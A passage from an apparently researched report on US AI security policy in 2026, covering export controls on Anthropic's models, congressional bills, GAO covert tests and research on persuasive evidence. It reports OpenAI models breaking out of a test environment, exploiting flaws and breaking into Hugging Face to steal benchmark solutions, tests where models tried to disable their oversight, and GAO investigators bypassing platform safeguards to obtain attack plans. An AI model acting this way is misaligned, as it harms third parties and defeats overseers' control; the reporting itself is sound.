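Trump signed the order nine days before Warner's statement. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he had postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he worried it could dull America's technological edge.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computers, with the NSA's director deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, officials had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order said these provisions did not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval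 of new models.

Other provisions required officials, within 30 days, to prioritise protecting national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks, and to form a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

An official who knew that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems would have had good reason to want these provisions. But the order does not mention a test, and what Anthropic had already published about Mythos was reason enough for most of the order. The company wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government on this approach over the previous ten weeks. That puts the start around 21 April, a day before NCITE's session and three weeks before the company's demonstration to the committee, so neither event can have started the work.

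### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released the same model with much heavier guardrails to the public as Fable 5. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5, found a way around some of its guardrails and told Anthropic.

According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, the day of Warner's statement, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

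The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. When the company did not, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. American export rules can treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

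Ten days after an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing, a company needed the government's permission to offer its product to most of the world. This didn't formally contradict the order, because Lutnick relied on export law. But one person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", and Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter's legal basis was very shaky.

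### Whether the test led to the directive

No public evidence ties the classified test to the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute, said the directive came after the government learned of the Amazon report.

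In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order of 2 June and had dismissed the Amazon finding. The first complaint is weak, because participation was voluntary and officials still had most of their 60 days left to design the arrangement. Anthropic said it had told the government about the release in advance and received explicit approval.

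Some weeks before the Fable release, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* quotes Wired's report that the company was SK Telecom, and that concern about its access, together with the Amazon report, convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic to protect its technology. SK Telecom denied any link with China, and a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off the access when asked.

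The evidence for a connection is circumstantial. The Washington Post reported, according to Herrera and Nolan's summary, that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The agency knew what Mythos had done in the test, and that knowledge probably influenced its advice. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed "the bar that Mythos set", and that the government's defences had to be strong enough before anyone released a model at that level. The official's remarks are equally consistent with a worry about classified systems and a general worry about hacking.

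However, Anthropic said that the directive did not affect its other models. If the test used Mythos Preview, as the dates suggest, the government restricted two newer models but not the one that had found the flaws. The directive also made the testers' work harder. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the agency had lost some of its access.

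After Warner's words spread, several writers made their own connection between what he described and the ban. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* added "that would explain the ban" in its headline. Virtual Uncle went further and argued that officials had never been worried about a fault that Anthropic could repair. But the company satisfied the government partly by repairing that fault, which counts against this argument.

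If the published accounts are right, officials responded fastest that spring to a technical report rather than a staged demonstration. The report was probably persuasive partly because the warning came from Jassy, whose own company, Amazon, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, the maker of the product he was warning about.

### The experts' letter and the end of the restriction

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the directive. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening, including security executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and the number later passed 100. Their central claim, quoted in SC Media, was that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting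 flaws but "not uniquely good".

The signatories' claims about the Amazon report were well supported. They said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could do what had alarmed the White House. Anthropic's later tests supported this. In one case Fable 5 had written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, some much weaker, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the report and signed the letter, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

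Their wider claim about Mythos-class models is harder to accept. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such vulnerabilities into fully autonomous attacks, and that Fable could not be told to find every flaw in a large system. Anthropic was promoting its product, but Stamos had no such motive, and his description suggests that the unguarded Mythos models were special. The letter was also written before the Associated Press report, in response to the Amazon finding, so it is not a rebuttal of whatever Mythos did in the classified test.

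Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly demanding guardrails that nobody could get around, which most specialists consider impossible at present. The government began to ease the controls on 26 June by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after eighteen days, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

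Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed nothing especially dangerous, and that the new filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and quick warnings when someone got past its guardrails.

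It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious such a bypass is. The first of the four proposed criteria is how much more a user can do with the bypass than with widely available tools. That comparison was missing when Garbarino typed his question in April.

These promises were voluntary, and Anthropic asked for regulation that would apply equally to every leading developer. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI, too, had already been asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, although an official had told Axios less than three weeks earlier that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats.

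## Real AI incidents, covert government tests and the political response since July 2026

After a real break-in in July 2026, Washington had more than demonstrations to argue about. On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had got into its systems. The company did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the attacker was its own software, which was supposed to be taking a test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

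### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computers. ExploitGym is a set of 898 problems that academic researchers made from real flaws in widely used programs. In each problem, a model is given a reported vulnerability and has to turn it into a working exploit. In the results published in May, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved the most problems, 157 (17%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

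OpenAI (2026) said it had run GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased prototype with reduced refusals and without the filters that protect its public products, to estimate the most they could do. The test machines had no direct internet connection and could only fetch software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face's production database and took the solutions.

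Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target or asked its permission, whereas the NSA's lawyers spent a year on consent before the 1997 exercise. Hugging Face also noticed the attack itself and reported it first, so OpenAI could not have invented it. A sceptic could still call part of the incident artificial, since OpenAI had lowered the guardrails and told the models to attack software. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. No outsider is known to have checked the spring demonstrations in this way.

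OpenAI's account grew more worrying over the summer. On 28 July it added that the models had used login details left exposed online to access four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report that followed on 26 August. OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and getting out of their test environments.

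Politicians soon wrote that the model "went rogue". OpenAI's description supports the narrower claim that the models pursued their assigned goal, solving the test, by means the company had never allowed. The difference affects the remedy. A developer needs a reliable way to stop a model that has purposes of its own, but when a model is too single-minded about an assigned task, the developer needs to notice in time, which OpenAI did not do.

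### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. They would have to remain technically able to stop a model from running or cut off its users, and report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. After such an incident, the secretary could order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

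Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names two events that prompted the bill, the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's use of export law in June to shut down Anthropic's models. Lieu emphasized the shutdown in his own article, arguing that Washington had been forced to improvise with a trade rule and that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The press release mentions neither of the spring sessions at which House members watched AI models. Its only staged evidence comes from a supporter at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, who cited controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight.

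The dates do not support the conclusion that an accident achieved in two days what the demonstrations had failed to achieve in three months. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website carries a printer's stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's first public statement and eight days before OpenAI's. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Moran had introduced a separate bill in late June on reporting AI incidents. The export controls of 12 June came before the draft and are much more likely to have shaped it.

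The break-in gave the sponsors a striking example and brought them attention. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that it prompted lawmakers who were "already on edge" about new models' hacking abilities to push for compulsory testing and incident reports. The spring demonstrations may have contributed to their concern, but the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been in the news for weeks and would have been enough to cause it.

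The bill fits the break-in badly because its text was written before the event became public. Its definition of a "covered incident" excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test. The government could argue that the models left the test when they left OpenAI's machines, but OpenAI could answer that they were still trying to solve the test. The bill also counts unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but nobody has reported harm on that scale. The sponsors' main example might therefore not count as an incident under the bill. The drafters seem to have assumed that tests stay inside the laboratory, as many people did until July.

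The bill would also have done little about April's unguarded models, because it covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service, not downloaded copies.

Lieu kept pressing for legislation in a television interview on 6 August. He said that hacks by AI agents had made the matter urgent, according to his office's summary, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). In 1998 the Solar Sunrise intrusions sped up a decision that the Pentagon was already preparing, but in the summer of 2026 House leaders had not committed to any of the several bills in preparation.

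### The warnings of September

The next shock was a public warning rather than a demonstration or an accident. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several former colleagues publicly agreed, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic. Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

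Coxon had reported a belief rather than a finding, but he got a broader reaction in three days than the April and May sessions combined. He had given up his shares in the company to speak, which made him hard to dismiss as a salesman. OpenAI's disclosure had also made it easier to imagine a model out of control. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, connects the warnings with the Hugging Face break-in and mentions a similar scare at Anthropic. An election was also eight weeks away. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, agreed within hours.

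The people who controlled the agenda were much calmer. The House had four working days left before the campaign, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use them on a narrow bill about data centres. He told CNN that emergency regulation would mean losing the race with China and that lawmakers should not panic, but he wanted Congress to sit down with the heads of the AI companies. According to the Associated Press, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September. He also wrote that day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

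*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon also rejected the extinction warning, while some AI researchers backed it. The Pentagon was not a neutral judge, because it was already in dispute with Anthropic.

Some doubters wanted Congress to do more about AI. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that people who brought such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. But the lawmaker supported a select committee, partly because its staff could learn the subject so that other lawmakers' staff wouldn't have to.

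Not all Republicans followed Trump. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) cited more than a dozen Republican lawmakers who had told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. That was unusual for a party that rarely contradicts him in public, but they were a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress.

### The charge of commercial self-interest

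Other Republicans thought the companies were after money. On 18 September, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) described growing suspicion of the industry's motives. Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans were dismissing the warnings as a money grab, and that they tended to trust the technology but distrust the largest companies making it. Their accusation was odd, since critics normally accuse an industry of hiding its products' dangers rather than inventing them.

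A company could profit from frightening people in several ways. It might win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, which is roughly what David Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting in 2025. It might also impress customers and investors, because a model that sounds dangerous sounds powerful. There is a trace of this in OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face, which mentions "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invites security teams to apply for access to its models. If every company slowed down together, the leading ones would also be harder to overtake.

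Some of the evidence fits the charge badly. Coxon lost money by speaking. The Kill Switch Act would bind only companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from such systems, so it would burden the firms that Republicans suspected of wanting regulation and spare their small competitors. The argument about a joint slowdown is harder to answer. Amodei may well have been sincere, but a company near the front loses less from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up, and an outsider cannot tell whether sincerity or self-interest motivated him when either would have led him to the same position.

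A company's motive matters more when outsiders can't check what it says. Hugging Face independently reported the break-in it suffered, so people can believe it happened without trusting OpenAI. Outsiders can't check a prediction that AI could kill everyone within a few years in the same way. They have to judge it largely by arguments that few of them can follow and by the character of the people making it. The suspicion of a money grab therefore did the most damage to the September warnings and very little to the July disclosure, although politicians on both sides tended to treat the two as one story.

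### The White House accord and the task force

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, Trump and the heads of technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, at the White House. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term, without changing the legal definition. The Washington Examiner (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

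Trump's public remarks do little to explain the change. Reuters reported that he said in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A voluntary accord is consistent with both statements. It also barely conflicts with the "hoax" remark, because a president who doubts the danger gives up very little by letting companies make promises.

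The timing suggests that political pressure influenced Trump. In the three weeks before the accord, the leaders of three rival companies asked for more caution and some lawmakers from his own party publicly disagreed with him. This is an inference from dates, and the evidence for Trump's reasons is much weaker than Lieu's account of his own. Still, there is no sign that a demonstration persuaded Trump.

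Some of what the government did after July would have happened without the break-in. In early August it introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release, for which the executive order of 2 June had set a 1 August deadline. AFP noted in September that its terms were unclear and that people in the industry doubted its force.

The accord was given deadlines on 3 December. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are to be hired, so it is unclear what the auditors will measure at first. Even so, there is now an official in charge and a timetable, and the AI demonstrations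 of the spring are not known to have achieved as much. Outside auditors could also reduce some of the suspicion about motives, if they are free to publish what they find.

### The covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

The GAO, which has no AI product to sell, had reported on the Pentagon's test attacks in 1996. On 18 November it released the results of its own attacks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how GAO investigators covertly tested the four most used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The method resembled a no-notice exercise, except that the systems' owners had not agreed to it.

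With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a vehicle bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified them only by letter. The safeguards reacted in every case, for instance by refusing a request, removing an answer or suspending an account, but the investigators always got past them with common techniques. Each platform then produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. The plans named specific places and methods. Both bomb plans gave an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans suggested only a season.

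GAO also checked the answers, which nobody is known to have done at the April session. Its staff watched the proposed sites and consulted specialists, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They judged all four plans sufficient for planning and carrying out an attack. The visits also turned up mistakes. In one case roads were in the wrong place, and in another high walls would have made the targets difficult to see (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026). A person who visited the site would discover such mistakes, so they do not make the plans harmless. But nobody could try the plans out, so "viable" was the judgment of experts who had allowed for some errors.

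GAO used only guarded models, and all of them eventually complied. This undermines the contrast that the presenters had drawn in April between guarded and unguarded models. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, described the finding as a failure of guardrails. The guardrails stopped a plain request but not a persistent, dishonest user who knew the usual tricks.

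GAO ran the test once on each platform, which is enough to prove that it can be done but not to show how often an attempt would succeed or which company's safeguards are weakest. GAO added that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators were presumably better at this than most people.

The larger gap is in the evidence for what the platforms added. In its online summary, GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new" and says the danger lies in speed, because the platforms assembled it into plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". GAO's summary of its method does not mention a second group of investigators doing the same job with a search engine, so the figure of weeks or months is a judgement, perhaps a sound one, and not a measurement. The trials on biological weapons did make such a comparison.

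#### What the companies replied

All four companies sent letters saying that they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Google correctly pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. GAO tested in the spring, signed its report on 16 October and released it a month later, and any audit of AI will have the same problem. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a newer model may have better safeguards but may also write better plans once somebody gets past them. Only a new test could show which change mattered more.

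Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful material by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and wrote that it took the finding seriously, but said it could not verify the results. GAO had kept details of the tests out of the published report so that nobody could copy them, and did not disclose which platform produced which plan. ABC News reported that the agency shared its findings with the companies on request, but it is unclear whether that included the full exchanges, which a company would need to check the findings. Secrecy had also made the results of Eligible Receiver hard to verify. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked diligently on safety with each release.

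Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, according to ABC News. Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with the help of its model, but failed.

#### Who asked for the tests

GAO's tests did not need to persuade Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who received them. She had requested the work as the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, and GAO began it in December 2025, before any of the events of 2026. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, and she promised that one of its first hearings would cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. She said the danger was "no longer theoretical", the same words Lieu's office had used in July about the break-in at Hugging Face. The phrase suited the break-in better, because GAO's four attacks were never carried out.

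### Bills, promises and rules in early December

By the first week of December the government had produced several new commitments and no new federal law on the safety of advanced models.

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Late June 2026 | Bill, not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Bill, not law |
| Security review of models before release | August 2026 | Introduced, voluntary |
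| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Signed, voluntary |
| Task force under Clayton | 4 October 2026 | Set up by the president |
| Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Due 31 December 2026 | Promised under the accord |
| Senate hearing on AI risks | Early 2027 | Promised by Hassan |

The binding rules on developers come from the states, not Congress, and California's predate the summer's events. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*.

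Members of Congress now disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about how much to do about it. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, promised in September to make AI a priority, but his party ranges from Sanders, who wants to stop the development of advanced systems, to members who would accept safety reviews and mandatory reports. Among Republicans, Luna failed to persuade Johnson to call a special session. Moran, whose name is on two of the bills, wants AI "to flourish" and asked for prudent lawmaking. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had been working on a federal framework since the spring, has a plan with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan that Politico called very different from the Kill Switch Act.

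Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Hassan can then hold hearings without asking the Republicans, but a law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

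## What research says about vivid evidence and suspicion of staging

People who stage demonstrations of a danger assume that officials will take it more seriously if they see it than if they only read about it. Psychologists have tested a simpler version of this idea for decades by comparing vivid messages with dull ones. In Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross's widely used 1980 definition, vivid information is emotionally interesting, easy to picture, and close to the audience in time, place or the senses. A recording of a colleague reading out his password has all these qualities.

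### Experiments with vivid messages

In a typical experiment, one group gets an argument with photographs, a personal story or colourful wording, another gets the same argument without them, and researchers then ask both groups for their opinions. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed such experiments in 1982 and judged the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all", as Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote them in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. Taylor and Thompson also suggested why laboratories might miss a real effect. A vivid message may work mainly by catching people's attention when many messages compete for it, and a laboratory volunteer has only one to look at.

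In 1993 Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly tested this explanation by letting some listeners pay attention to whatever they liked. Those listeners found the vivid message less persuasive than the plain one, and a second experiment gave the same result. Smith and Shaffer offered a reason in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000). One of the 1993 messages argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, and its vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". People who picture such a terrorist on their own flight probably want to be told about the threat, which is the opposite of what the message argued.

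Smith and Shaffer therefore proposed that vivid details help only when they fit the argument. They gave 45 students health advice in three versions. One warned that drinking slows reactions and causes "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", another that it slows them "to a snail's pace", and the third was plain. Students who read the first version recalled about 6.5 arguments on average, compared with 4.2 for each of the others. By this reasoning, the Aurora video should have worked well, because the smoking generator showed the damage the engineers were warning about. Casagrande's test tubes should have worked less well, because they drew attention to the DNA instead of the chatbot's contribution. But people can remember an argument without being persuaded by it. Blondé and Girandola compared 31 experiments on attitudes and found no reliable difference between vivid details that fitted the argument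 and those that did not.

Their meta-analysis pooled the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found a more positive average effect than the 1982 review had suggested. It measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary.

| Experiments included | Effect on attitudes (*d*) | Effect on intentions (*d*) |
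|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without small samples | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.31 means that the average person who got the vivid message scored higher than about 62% of those who got the plain one. That share would be 57% at a *d* of 0.17 and 50% with no effect. The true average effect may be nearer 0.17. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported no significant effect without giving the numbers, which pushes the average up. They thought it unlikely that journals' preference for positive results had distorted their findings, but their test for this narrowly failed to detect a problem.

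The results also varied widely between experiments. Vividness worked better when people remembered more of the message. It also changed attitudes more on pleasant subjects, such as products for sale, than on unpleasant ones, such as diseases, which is discouraging for anyone trying to warn people about a danger. The medium may matter too. Shen, Sheer and Li combined 25 studies in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* and found that stories had a very small effect overall, a correlation of 0.063. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, while printed ones did not.

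### Experiments with politicians

Few researchers have run such experiments on politicians, and those who have mostly used emails and survey questions. Cruz knew of no earlier research on how anecdotes affect the way politicians process information (*The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, 2025). Recent large projects also study written evidence. For example, in November 2025 The People Lab surveyed 1,713 local policymakers in the United States about the kinds of evidence they use when deciding whether to expand a policy (*What policymakers want*, 2026). None of these studies showed a politician a staged attack.

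Cruz surveyed about 300 elected officials in Chile. Some read about Jorge, a patient whom a hospital had treated badly, and learned that only 1% of its users complained. The others read that Jorge's treatment had been excellent and that 20% complained. On a scale from 1 to 10, the first group rated the hospital at 4.3 and the second at 6.8, so one man's experience outweighed a twentyfold difference in complaints. Cruz did not tell them what complaint rate was normal, which may have made the percentages easier to ignore. Elsewhere in the survey, the officials remembered a story better than a statistic. But a personal angle did not make them more likely to choose a news article, and about four in five chose an article on drought over one on wildfires however the headline was worded.

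The evidence on attention is mixed. In late 2021 two political scientists, Schiff and Schiff, emailed roughly 7,300 American state legislators about AI. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reported that emails with a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, raised engagement by 30% over emails that only introduced the organisation. Expert information worked equally well. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending an online seminar, so the experiment measured interest in the subject, not support for a law.

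Personal stories may even have discouraged policymakers in Canada's Northwest Territories from attending a briefing. In *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023) invited 263 policymakers and advisers to a ten-minute online session. Four of the 133 whose invitation included stories attended, compared with 10 of the other 130. With so few attending, the difference could easily be chance. Another trial with American state legislators, *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, found that only 2% to 3% clicked on a policy brief, whichever version they received. Officials who sit through an hour-long demonstration have already given the subject far more attention than most recipients gave these emails.

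Getting leaders' attention does not ensure that they judge the evidence well. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence* tested 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. They rated unreliable evidence as somewhat less informative, but when the reported effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence did. Demonstrations usually present large effects, such as the penetration of a whole network or the collapse of a power supply, and a spectacular result may make officials less likely to ask how the organisers obtained it.

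Prior opinions also weaken the effect of evidence. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) found that Danish politicians misread evidence that conflicted with their views, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers had also expected that enough evidence would eventually win the politicians over. Instead, according to their own summary for Good Authority, *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, more evidence made the politicians rely more heavily on what they already thought. A second or third demonstration may therefore do little to persuade an official who objects to the proposed remedy on principle.

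### Why a suspected motive weakens a message

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), by the marketing scholars Friestad and Wright, explains how people respond when they realise that somebody is trying to persuade them. Over a lifetime, people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to deal with them. Once people recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently. For example, a customer who recognises a salesman's compliment as a tactic takes it as information about the salesman rather than about the jacket. Similarly, an official who suspects that an agency wants a bigger budget may treat a successful break-in as evidence of the agency's ambitions rather than of the network's weakness.

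In an experiment from 2000 that *Persuasion and attitude change* describes, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found that whether people look for a motive depends on how readily one comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. An official watching a dramatic event may accept it at the time and become suspicious later, when a colleague mentions the budget request. Suspicion need not lead to rejection, because people also judge whether a tactic is fair. An official can believe that the red team's employer wants money and still accept that the team tested the network properly.

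Most research on the model concerns consumers and advertising, but one experiment tested something close to it on legislators. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, arranged briefings for members of a Southern state's lower house on bills to help veterans. Some members were briefed by a legislative staffer, and others were given the same information by an advocate who was a disabled veteran and knew many of them. The staffer raised the rate at which legislators publicly backed a bill by about 4 percentage points, adjusting for chance differences in the bills. The advocate had no detectable effect, even though he had met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him.

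The advocate had lived with the problem and had the more moving personal story, so if vividness persuades, he should have had the advantage. He also had an obvious cause to promote. The experiment had only one staffer and one advocate, so personality could explain part of the difference. Three further experiments with professional lobbyists in a Northern state also found no effect, but they relied mainly on email and measured whether legislators posted their support on Twitter.

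Personal experience does seem to help a sender get noticed. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, describes trials in which lawmakers clicked on a fact sheet more often when senders wrote about their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. Telling somebody else's story did not help and sometimes reduced engagement. The researchers thought lawmakers might have found these stories inauthentic, but did not test this. The results are compatible with the veterans experiment, since sponsoring a bill is a public commitment and clicking on a link is not.

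Some suspicion is reasonable, because people do present evidence differently when they want to persuade. In an experiment described in a University of Warwick briefing, experts used words instead of numbers 12.5% of the time when their goal was accuracy and 41% of the time when it was persuasion. It can also be sensible for an advocate with sound evidence to choose a striking single case. Bardhi and Bobkova show mathematically that single cases vary more than averages do, so a single case is more likely to be unusually favourable to the advocate. This works best when the advocate needs to win over only a narrow group. Officials should therefore ask how many cases the presenter looked at before choosing one.

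### A calculation: success under suspicion

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a computer system is weak. An honest attack succeeds 95% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be weak and 800 strong, and honest attacks would succeed against 190 of the weak ones and 80 of the strong ones. After seeing a success, the observer should therefore put the chance that the system is weak at 190 ÷ 270, or about 70%.

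Now suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that the organisers staged the attack to guarantee its success. Half of the 1,000 attacks then succeed whether the system is weak or strong, and the other half work as before. That gives 195 successes against weak systems and 440 against strong ones, and 195 ÷ 635 is about 31%. After seeing a successful attack, he therefore raises his estimate that the system is weak from 20% to 31%, instead of to 70%.

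The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

Belief after a success = *p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*] ÷ {*p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*] + (1 − *p*) × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*]}

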